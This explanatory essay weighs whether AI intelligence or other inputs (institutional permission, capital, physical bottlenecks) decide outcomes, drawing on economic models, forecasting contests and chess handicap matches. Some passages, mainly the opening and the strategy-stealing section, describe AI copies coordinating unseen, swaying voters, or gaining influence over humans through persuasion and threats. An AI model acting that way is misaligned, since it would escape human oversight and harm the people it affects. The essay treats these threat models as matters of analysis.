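Patel's argument about groups may also count against his conclusion about AI. If intelligence is useful mainly when many minds cooperate, a system that can run as thousands of copies already has that group. One reader replied to Patel's essay that humans might be unable to stop thousands of nearly identical copies with shared goals, or even notice what they were doing. Another reader added that an AI could talk individually to every voter in an election.

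Copying an AI system solves the problem of getting the copies to cooperate, but it does not give them a licence, a budget or anyone else's trust. A thousand copies of Richard Trevithick with no money would still have needed someone to pay for their steam engines. But powerful people also gain by hiring physicists, and an AI with some money could hire both people and other AIs. How much copying helps therefore depends on whether outsiders are willing to deal with the system, or with someone acting for it.

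### Power that institutions can withhold

Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that to know what AI will do to the world, we should study power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. They credit technology for the growth in human power, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help.

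*AI as Normal Technology* replaces "intelligence" with two concepts, capability and power, and denies that more capability automatically brings more power. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, identifies this as the central point of dispute with people who expect superintelligence. If greater capability inevitably makes a system more powerful, safety depends on keeping control of a powerful system. If it does not, institutions can decide who uses the system, for what, and under which constraints. A bank, for example, can refuse to let an AI approve loans, no matter how well it judges them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes the future described in the paper as one where people and organizations keep control, and where more and more human work consists of directing AI.

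Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), says that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the system. An AI could not remove such limits by improving its own design, because a better program still lacks permission to act. This directly answers Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement. But the guide concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

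Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI's economic effects to take decades. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, divides the process into four stages:

| Stage | What slows it down |
|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | The gap between doing something once and doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | The time people need to learn, and safety concerns |
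| Adaptation | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

The historical model is the electrification of factories, where owners had to reorganize production to get the full benefit. According to the slides, about 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. These figures are now old and come from a time when AI systems were much weaker.

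The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Kapoor and Narayanan had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The Project points out that doctors and lawyers, meanwhile, began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to decide. It cites a survey in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

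The guide answers that having access to a tool, or using it occasionally, is different from reorganizing work around it. It cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often to transcribe notes, but only about 12 percent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The two sides are partly measuring different things. Widespread use by individuals is good evidence that people will not wait for official approval, but weak evidence that hospitals or courts have handed over any authority.

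Average adoption may matter less if a few institutions matter most. The AI Futures Project focuses on AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation of their internal work and are skilled at using their own models. If they built a superintelligence, the project argues, it could help persuade officials to remove the bureaucratic rules that slow everyone else. External limits would then hold only as long as the system could not persuade people to lift them. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI can be far more persuasive than trained people. Whether they are right depends on how close people already are to the limits of persuasion.

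The argument from slow adoption has a large exception. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse instead rests on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares. Authority and trust therefore limit what AI does inside a hospital much more than what a criminal does with it.

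### When thinking is for sale

Capital could also decide the outcome because anyone with enough money could buy intelligence. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains this with a simple model in which today's resources produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls today's resources controls what they produce. If everyone reinvests everything, each owner's share stays the same, so someone who owns 1 percent of the world's resources today would still own 1 percent in a thousand years.

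Owners who save more of their returns than others gain a larger share of all resources, even if they are no more intelligent. Suppose resources earn 10 percent a year, the owner of 1 percent reinvests all their returns, and everyone else spends half of theirs. The small owner's wealth grows by 10 percent a year and everyone else's by 5 percent, so the small owner has half of everything after about 99 years.

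History has not looked much like this. Christiano's main explanation is that people are the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation. Parents and rulers have limited control over what their successors want, so wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on who has influence today.

Machine intelligence could change that. If machines do most work so cheaply that human wages fall below what people need to live on, value will come from machines, land, natural resources and ideas, which, unlike human workers, can be owned. Those who hold capital when this happens could keep their influence for a very long time. Christiano calls this plausible but far from certain.

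Intelligence is highly productive in this model, but it does not decide who gets ahead, because every owner can buy it. This conclusion would fail if one company had a much better AI and refused to sell access. It would also fail if governments taxed or seized the wealth, because property depends on an authority that enforces it.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The model also assumes that owners can get AI to work for them. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) covers the case where some AI systems pursue goals of their own. The assumption is that humans with similar resources could use a strategy comparable to any such an AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, and would gain about as much. They would not have to decide in advance what to do with that influence.

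The name comes from a proof in game theory about symmetric games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move, then pretend to be the second player and use that strategy, so both players would win. Since this is impossible, the second player has no winning strategy.

Applied to AI, the idea is that if humans start with 99 percent of the resources and can copy whatever works, they should end up with about 99 percent of the influence. An AI with unwanted goals could be highly intelligent and still have little influence, because humans would have equally intelligent AI systems of their own.

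This depends on conditions that may not hold. Humans need AI systems that are as capable as rival systems and actually work for them. It may be easier to build AI that pursues goals people can check, such as profit, than AI that pursues what they would want after careful thought. People may also misunderstand a strategy and stop their AI from using it, or give their resources to a system that merely seems trustworthy. Humans are also vulnerable to persuasion, and they need food and a habitable planet, which an AI may not.

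Threats are another problem, because in real conflicts one side's loss is not always the other's gain. Suppose sides A and B each have a button, and whoever presses it has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of destroying everything for both. A gets the first chance to press, pass or surrender, then B does. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

Each side values its own victory at 3 and destruction at 0. But A values a victory by B at 2, while B values a victory by A at 0. If A passes, B will press, because a 60 percent chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. A's options are then worth:

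- 1.8 for pressing the button
- 1.2 for passing, since B will press
- 2 for surrendering

A surrenders, although both sides have the same button and A moves first. B gains everything because it values a peaceful defeat less than A does. An AI indifferent to what humans value could have the same advantage over them, even if they matched it in intelligence and resources.

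## The case that intelligence stops helping when other inputs run short

If the scarcest input sets the limit, the most important input should change as AI improves. More intelligence helps a great deal while intelligence is scarce, but much less once other inputs are scarcer.

### Five limits on what intelligence can do

The best-known statement of this view is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests similarly asking how large the marginal returns to intelligence are for a particular task, and how soon they arrive.

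Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It consists of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies have no bodies, but they can direct people and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei doubts that they would transform the world within days, and he also doubts that they would add very little. He expects five things to hold them back:

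- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and a well-behaved AI would respect them.
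- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Chaos is an especially hard limit to overcome because small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days, and measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty.

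Most of the other limits are softer. Amodei expects them to constrain intelligence heavily at first, then less as AI systems find ways around them, though never around all of them. An AI system can't make mice age faster, but it might develop a test on cells that replaces the mice. It could also help build a bigger accelerator or make clinical trials cheaper. In terms of the production function, intelligence is a poor substitute for other inputs in the short run and a better one later.

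He is most optimistic about biology. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, because the same few people often make several of them, often on small budgets, and many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes in general.

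This is good evidence that ideas were the scarce input in those cases. But the list includes only successes, so it leaves out any discovery still waiting for a better instrument or a ten-year trial. People who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories and students, not only better ideas.

In a LessWrong discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. The reader saw no argument for why progress would stop there. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, where he says he thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish.

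The footnote's answer to the objection holds only if the limits stay fixed. Amodei himself expects intelligence to find ways around them, and a far more intelligent system might find those ways much sooner. His forecast therefore depends on the workarounds being slow for everyone. That seems right for a particle accelerator, which takes years to build whoever designs it, but it is less clear for a problem that people could solve next week if they knew how.

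### An economy with a physical and an intelligence sector

Two models from 2025 make the idea precise enough to calculate with. The first, by the AI researcher Kording and the economist Marinescu (2025), covers the whole economy. Their paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, first divides production into two sectors.

The intelligence sector covers everything that people can do remotely. AI and workers together produce its output, I. The physical sector covers everything that requires someone or something to be there, including surgery and classroom teaching, which also take a lot of thought. Machines and workers produce its output, P. The two outputs then combine into total output Y:

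Y = (τ·P^ρ + (1−τ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This is the same production function as before, with τ (tau) as the weight on the physical sector. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, then ρ is negative, and I^ρ shrinks towards zero as I grows. Output therefore approaches a ceiling:

Y → τ^(1/ρ)·P

When other inputs are limited, adding intelligence can eventually stop raising output, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation. Better software can help a car factory waste less steel, but it can't make cars without steel. If the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and other inputs, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 1 or more, there is no ceiling on how much output more intelligence can add.

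Their baseline has an elasticity of 0.6, which makes ρ about −0.67, and a τ of 0.2. If both sectors start at 1 and only the intelligence sector grows, these values give:

| Output of the intelligence sector | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 |
| Unlimited | 11.2 |

The first tenfold increase more than quadruples total output, while the third adds only about a fifth. But an economy eleven times as large would still be very different, so saturation doesn't imply that AI has a small effect.

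The height of the ceiling is also very uncertain. It falls to 4.8 if τ is 0.35 and rises to about 32 if τ is 0.1. Kording and Marinescu chose their τ for illustration. Nobody has measured the elasticity between the two sectors directly, so they used an estimate of how easily machines replace workers in American manufacturing.

As AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers move into the physical sector. Cheap intelligence pushes wages up by making physical work more valuable, but the extra workers push them down because they compete for that work and share the same machines. In the baseline, wages are proportional to (Y/β)^(1−ρ), where β is the share of workers in the physical sector.

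Wages can fall while the economy grows. Suppose automation raises β from 30 to 36 percent. Wages then fall by about 13 percent if output rises by 10 percent, but rise by about 14 percent if output rises by 30 percent.

The simulations give quite different paths for wages, depending on how fast AI grows and how well it can replace physical output:

| Amount of AI | Elasticity | Wages |
|---|---|---|
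| Fixed | 0.6 | Rise, then fall as full automation approaches |
| Doubles every 6 months | 0.6 | Rise quickly, then level off |
| Doubles every 24 months | 0.6 | Rise more slowly, without a fall |
| Doubles every 24 months | 1.33 | Fall before full automation, then grow without limit |

In the runs with growing AI, automating every intelligence task takes five years. A higher elasticity raises output because AI can replace more of what the physical sector does. But for the same reason, it can hurt workers during the transition, since they have moved into physical work.

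These runs hold the stock of physical machines (P) fixed. Anyone who thinks intelligence is decisive will object that a very capable system could design robots and the factories to make them, so P would grow too. Kording and Marinescu reply that physical things have become cheaper far more slowly than AI. The average price of an industrial robot fell about fivefold in thirty years, from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000. The price of getting AI to do a given task halves roughly every six months, which would reduce it about a thousandfold in five years.

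That is a good reason to expect physical bottlenecks at first, but it is weaker evidence about the long run, because people designed all the robots in that price record. Kording and Marinescu also accept that technology might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise the elasticity and perhaps remove the ceiling.

### How much AI could speed up research

The second model, from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), applies the same reasoning to a single field of research. It treats research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code and running an experiment. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks.

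Jones represents bottlenecks with a number θ (theta), which determines how results on individual tasks combine into a rate of progress. If θ is 1, progress is the ordinary average, and a very good result on one task can make up for poor results on the others. If θ is −1, progress is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the weakest tasks. This corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, so progress levels off even if one task improves without limit.

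A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between machines and people to make the fastest progress. If s is the share it spends on machines, a 1 percent improvement in the machines speeds up progress by s percent. In the United States and other rich countries, about two-thirds of research spending goes on labour, so Jones sets s at one-third.

Large improvements do less than this suggests. If machines become λ (lambda) times as productive at the tasks they already do, and θ is −1, then

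speed-up = 1 / (1 − s·(1 − 1/√λ))²

With s = 1/3 and λ = 100, the bracket is 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.7, so research is 1/0.49 ≈ 2.04 times as fast. If λ is infinite, the bracket is 2/3 and the speed-up is 2.25. Making the machines a hundred times better therefore gives most of the speed-up that perfect machines would.

Even a factor of 2.25 is probably too high, because the machines in the calculation include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, which AI does not replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, infinite intelligence speeds up research by a factor of 1.44.

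The results change completely if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. With infinitely productive machines and the same s and θ, the speed-up is 2.25/h², where h is the fraction of their current tasks that people keep:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25 percent | 4 |
| 50 percent | 9 |
| 90 percent | 225 |

So how much of the work AI can do matters much more than how well it does a small part of it. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. With these numbers, AI can't reach that speedup, however intelligent it is, until it has taken over about half of human researchers' work.

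Productivity still matters once AI does most tasks. Suppose machines start with half of all tasks and then take on 90 percent of the tasks humans still do. Research goes only about twice as fast if the machines are no more productive than before, but about 59 times as fast if they are a hundred times as productive.

All this depends on θ. In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical field. Those estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they may not hold for machines. Jones also argues from experience. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

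The model predicts large differences between fields. In pure mathematics nearly every task is thinking, so AI could take over almost all of them. Results from 2026 fit this prediction well. The economist Noah Smith (2026) notes on his blog Noahpinion that an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. AI should help less with drug development, where much of the work is experimental.

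Jones expects a second set of bottlenecks, which he calls a double bottleneck, when the results of different fields combine into economic growth, because the slowest-moving areas hold back the total. But a modest acceleration would still matter a great deal if it lasted. Productivity growth of 1.8 percent a year multiplies living standards about 15-fold in 150 years, while 2.6 percent multiplies them nearly 50-fold. Going from 1.8 to 2.6 percent is the same 1.44-fold speed-up as in the case where AI does only half of the machine tasks. Sustaining it would probably take further improvements in AI, since Jones cites evidence that progress gets harder as a field advances.

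The model leaves out the possibility that AI changes the list of tasks. For example, a test on cells could replace a year of animal experiments rather than speed them up. This is the kind of workaround Amodei has in mind, and it would make today's estimates of θ too pessimistic. But new tools can also create new work for people, which would have the opposite effect.

### Whether intelligence has a ceiling of its own

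In both models, intelligence can grow forever but its benefit levels off. François Chollet separately claims that intelligence itself has a maximum. In posts from March 2026, which Smith quotes, Chollet says that his conversion ratio has an "optimality bound". In his view, improving intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Once the ball is very nearly a sphere, it can't get much rounder.

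Evidence contains only so much information, so there must be a limit to how much intelligence can improve predictions. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and nothing else about the throw is known, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 60 percent of the time. A person who notices the bias after a few hundred throws can then predict as well as a superintelligence could.

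Chollet accepts that even smart individuals have not reached the bound on harder problems. He also accepts that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he counts these as separate from intelligence and says people can mostly get them from external tools.

Whether intelligence stops helping depends partly on how it is defined. On Legg and Hutter's measure, a system that achieves more because it can hold more in mind is more intelligent, so their measure could keep rising after Chollet's ratio had stopped. The rest of the question is empirical, and mathematics offers evidence against a ceiling near the human level in that field. Mathematicians working on the Jacobian conjecture had computers, libraries and colleagues to help them for decades, but still did not reach the answer.

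Kapoor and Narayanan make a narrower claim that is easier to test. They agree that AI can far surpass people in a few areas where speed matters, such as chess. But they think many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", which is unavoidable because the outcome is partly random, and that people are already close to the best possible performance on these tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

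### Testing the limit on forecasting

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a suitable contest. It compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, with those of the ten best AI bots. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average scores so far:

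| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82 percent as much probability as the Pros did. By summer 2026 the figure was 99.7 percent, and the gap was far too small to distinguish from chance.

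The Pros also had advantages over the bots. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, they had three days for each question that spring and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had only 90 minutes. Individual Pros are still hard to beat, though less so than before. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

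About half of the dispute over this result concerns questions taken from prediction markets, where forecasters can see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it. A bot that copied the price would therefore look excellent. The superforecasters did not clearly beat the price either, so these questions are a weak test of whose judgement is better.

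Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also disputes that language models have matched superforecasters. It reports that they have not done so in the company's work for clients, but admits that the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he had changed his mind by August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI is now close to top human performance.

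So AI has caught up with trained teams without clearly passing them, and Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction still stands. It is hard to say how much this supports their explanation, because AI and the teams would score about the same if both had reached the limit of what anyone can predict, but also if AI were improving fast and had only just caught up. The Metaculus questions are also not a pure test of the prediction, since they cover company results and petrol prices as well as geopolitics.

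People may not have been at the limit. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge them 60 days ahead. Much of the ordinary forecasters' error was therefore avoidable, although it might have looked like chance to them. Much of the superforecasters' remaining error could be avoidable too.

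The next few seasons should be more informative. If the bots' score stays near zero while the underlying models keep improving, irreducible error will look like the right explanation. If it rises to +5 or +10 and stays there, people were not near the limit. Kapoor and Narayanan say it is unclear how much to allow for small human weaknesses such as poor calibration, so a narrow AI lead might not settle the argument.

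### What copying, speed and vast data could add

Smith takes Chollet's ceiling seriously and had suggested something similar a year earlier. He argues that AI could transform production even if it never reasons much better than the most thoughtful people, because it combines human-like reasoning with a computer's abilities.

One of these abilities is copying. The supply of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, but a company can get more AI workers by building more data centres. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. A large data centre could also do physical work by controlling robots as small as ants. In Kording and Marinescu's terms, the robots would enlarge the physical sector, so the ceiling would rise with the amount of AI. Someone has to pay for the hardware, as with the copies in Yudkowsky's argument.

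Speed and attention to detail could help with knowledge that nobody has written down. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chip-making machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee knows how Zeiss makes them, because the method consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce. This makes the method very hard to steal.

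Smith imagines an American company that refines rare earths, a trade in which Chinese firms have spent four decades collecting such tricks. The company could put sensors throughout its plant, record its workers on camera, and use AI to look for small improvements. It would test each one, keep those that worked, and repeat the process. This seems plausible, though workers would have to accept being recorded, and AI would mainly shorten the time between trials, because each trial would still take as long as the chemistry takes.

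Smith's most speculative idea is that there are "cloud laws", regularities that a machine could use but that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Linguists spent decades looking for compact rules behind human communication, with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone being able to state the rules. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas or turbulent air might follow such laws too.

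Language may be an unusually favourable case, because people had already written so much text. There is no comparable record of plasmas, and economic history happened only once, so missing data could stop the search for cloud laws long before any limit on intelligence did. But if such laws turn up in many fields, it will be hard to argue that reasoning can't improve much beyond the human level. Finding patterns that no group of people could find in the same data is a gain in intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it, and Smith agrees that it would prove Chollet wrong.

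## How much material disadvantage skill can overcome in chess

Chess can be used to measure how far intelligence makes up for a lack of resources, because a player's skill is measurable and anyone can remove some of a program's pieces before a game and see how much worse it does. Most real examples can't be used this way, because nobody knows how much intelligence or how many resources the winner had.

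Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If a player rated A meets one rated B, the first player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A chess player's expected score is 0.5 against an equally rated opponent, 0.76 with a 200-point rating lead, and 0.91 with a 400-point lead. A master is rated about 2200 by FIDE, the international chess federation, and the world's best player just over 2800. The strongest programs are rated around 3600.

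Material means the pieces on the board. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and the queen as 9. The stronger player can give a handicap, or "odds", by starting without a piece to make an uneven game interesting. Each handicap has a break-even rating, at which an opponent scores half the points. Break-even ratings measure how much extra skill replaces a given amount of material, and their counterpart in economics is the elasticity of substitution.

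The number of rating points a piece is worth depends on how strong the players are. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* (2022), Hintze had the program Stockfish play itself at 20 strengths and with 21 choices of missing pieces. The same missing piece was worth more rating points for the weakest and strongest versions than for those in between. For human players, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman thinks a knight is worth about 1,000 points near the level of an international master (roughly 2400), but perhaps 50 between eight-year-olds, who often lose pieces by accident. Hintze's results and Kaufman's estimate differ for weak players, possibly because a weak version of Stockfish doesn't blunder the way a child does.

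### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the forum writer titotal tried several handicaps against Stockfish 14, which is rated about 3549. Titotal, rated roughly 1100, could expect to score less than one point in a million normal games against it.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Result for titotal |
|---|---|
| Queen | Lost only 1 game in 10 |
| Two bishops | Won 2 games out of 4 |
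| Rook | Lost about 20 games before the first draw, then took about 30 more to win one |
| Knight | Lost every game |

titotal's method was to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces at every opportunity. This didn't work nearly as well with an extra rook, because a rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had won back most of the difference. So the amateur had more material from the start but could not use it when it was needed.

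titotal concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. That is true in chess, since nobody can win with a bare king. But the experiment put the limit in the wrong place, because Stockfish is a poor program for this job.

### Programs that allow for human error

Stockfish looks for the move that works best against perfect replies. When it starts without a queen, every move loses against perfect replies, so its search gives little preference to moves that would confuse a human. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that even the best programs before 2023 could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds.

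Volunteers then adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. At first they only changed its settings. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the ordinary networks played badly with several pieces missing, and sometimes seemed to play as if a missing bishop were still there. The volunteers later trained networks specially for these games, typically using 100,000 to 500,000 games in which Leela played against networks that imitate humans (Kaufman, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*).

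Joshi also changed how Leela searches. Leela normally explores many possible continuations and pays more attention to the opponent's best replies as it goes. If it searches long enough, it finds an answer to all of its own tricks and stops trying them. Joshi's method studies the opponent's replies only briefly and then freezes the probability of each one, while Leela goes on improving its own moves. Joshi tested both versions without a queen against the same opponent:

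| Positions searched per move | Win rate, assuming strong replies | Win rate, assuming fallible replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

At 800 positions per move, the new assumption about the opponent raised the win rate from 35 to 58 percent with no extra material and about the same computing. Under the old assumption, searching 25 times as many positions made the results worse. Extra computing helped only when the program modeled its opponent realistically.

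Against people online, the change was worth about 150 rating points. A larger network for games without a queen later added about 50 points in tests against other programs. The gain from Joshi's method is best understood as coming from knowledge of the opponent, and it wouldn't carry over to every opponent. Moves that set traps for a fallible player can be objectively bad. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, thinks this is probably why Leela occasionally blunders when it plays without a queen.

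Leela's results against grandmasters improved quickly. In March 2024, David Navara beat Leela 7–3 in fast games that it started without a knight. With a network trained for handicaps, Leela beat Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5. Joel Benjamin still won a slow match 4.5–3.5 in January 2025, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. But Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost 14–2 in blitz at the same handicap. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 even with an extra rook.

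### The Jerusalem match

Blitz gives a person only a few minutes for the whole game, so these defeats might mostly show that people play badly in a hurry. In a match in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, each person had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Nineteen players met at a chess club and played online against Leela, most with an extra rook. Wins and draws earned prize money, and playing at the club ruled out secret help from a computer.

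Leela played at blitz speed. One home computer ran up to 12 games at once, and an older one handled the rest. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results with a rook missing, along with earlier blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50:

| Games without a rook | Opponents' average rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
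| Slow games in Jerusalem | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |
| Blitz against top-50 grandmasters | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |

A performance rating is the rating that would normally produce the same score against the same opponents. Leela's performance rating in Jerusalem was that of a strong master, even though it played without one of its rooks. Because that rating is based on only 31 games, it could easily be 100 points too high or too low.

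Leela mostly won in complicated positions where the human eventually missed something. No player with an accuracy below 97 percent, as judged by Stockfish, beat it, and some lost with 90 to 92 percent. The five people who won simplified into endgames where their extra material was decisive.

Kaufman, who runs the programs, puts the gap between the two performance ratings at about 600 points and attributes it to the difference in the humans' thinking time. In a 60-move game, the Jerusalem players had two hours, 24 times as long as the blitz players' five minutes. On this estimate, each doubling of a person's thinking time raised their performance rating by about 130 points.

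But the opponents also differed, and Leela tends to have a higher performance rating against stronger players. One reason is that it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, its performance rating was 2417. With that figure, the gap falls to about 490 points, close to the usual estimate of 500 for normal chess. More time therefore clearly helped people a great deal, but it is less clear that it helps more in handicap games than in normal ones.

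### Break-even ratings

A later contest showed that even one extra second per move matters. In March 2026, Leela played blitz without its queen against titled players who were missing a knight. The strongest players did so badly at three minutes per game that Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Wins against Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second added over a minute to a three-minute clock. Leela's performance fell by more than 100 points, although the players had also practiced more by then. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, finished with a winning score (20–14), and he had lost on his first day.

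The next table combines estimates from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the Jerusalem report and Kaufman's posts.

| Missing from Leela's side | Human's time | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | About 2600 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | About 2400 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | About 2000 |
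| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | About 2900 |
| Queen, with the human missing a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | About 2600 |
| Queen | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 2767 on Lichess |

The last figure is a rating on Lichess, the website where Leela plays. In the March contest, a performance of 2614 on the FIDE scale corresponded to 2860 on Lichess. The queen estimate is also for games in which Leela plays White and moves first. When Leela played Black, the break-even rating was 160 points lower.

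Two of the estimates for slow games are little more than informed guesses, because Leela played only two games without a knight in Jerusalem and five without two knights. Uri Blass, who organized the match, had doubted a month earlier that any program could give a knight to the world's best players in slow games. He also predicted, in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, that people would learn from an even match and win the next one. Xiong's recovery fits this prediction, but nobody has tested it with the best players in slow games.

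Ordinary online games provide far more data, since Leela's handicap programs had played more than a million by December 2025. But people choose which games to play. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which compares results by handicap and rating, suggests that players who start winning often stop or choose a harder handicap, while losing players keep trying. Players may also copy Leela's fast pace, or resign early because the games don't affect their ratings. The author guesses that this inflates Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

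The Jerusalem match mostly avoided these problems, but players who won with an extra rook in the first round got only an extra knight in the second, so Leela did not play them again at the larger handicap.

### When few pieces remain

Skill helps less as pieces leave the board. Suppose Leela starts without its queen, so the human has 39 points of material against 30. If they trade all their bishops and knights, the human has 27 against 18. If they also trade the rooks, it is 17 against 8, and the human has more than twice as much material. The difference is still 9 points, but Leela has only its king and pawns left to play with.

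Fewer pieces also mean fewer possible moves and fewer ways to set a trap. One person who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess played against Leela when it was missing both bishops and both knights. After several losses and a draw, the newcomer won by trading pieces until they could examine every threat. With only a couple of pieces left, Leela sometimes still draws but usually loses, so its networks are trained to avoid forced exchanges.

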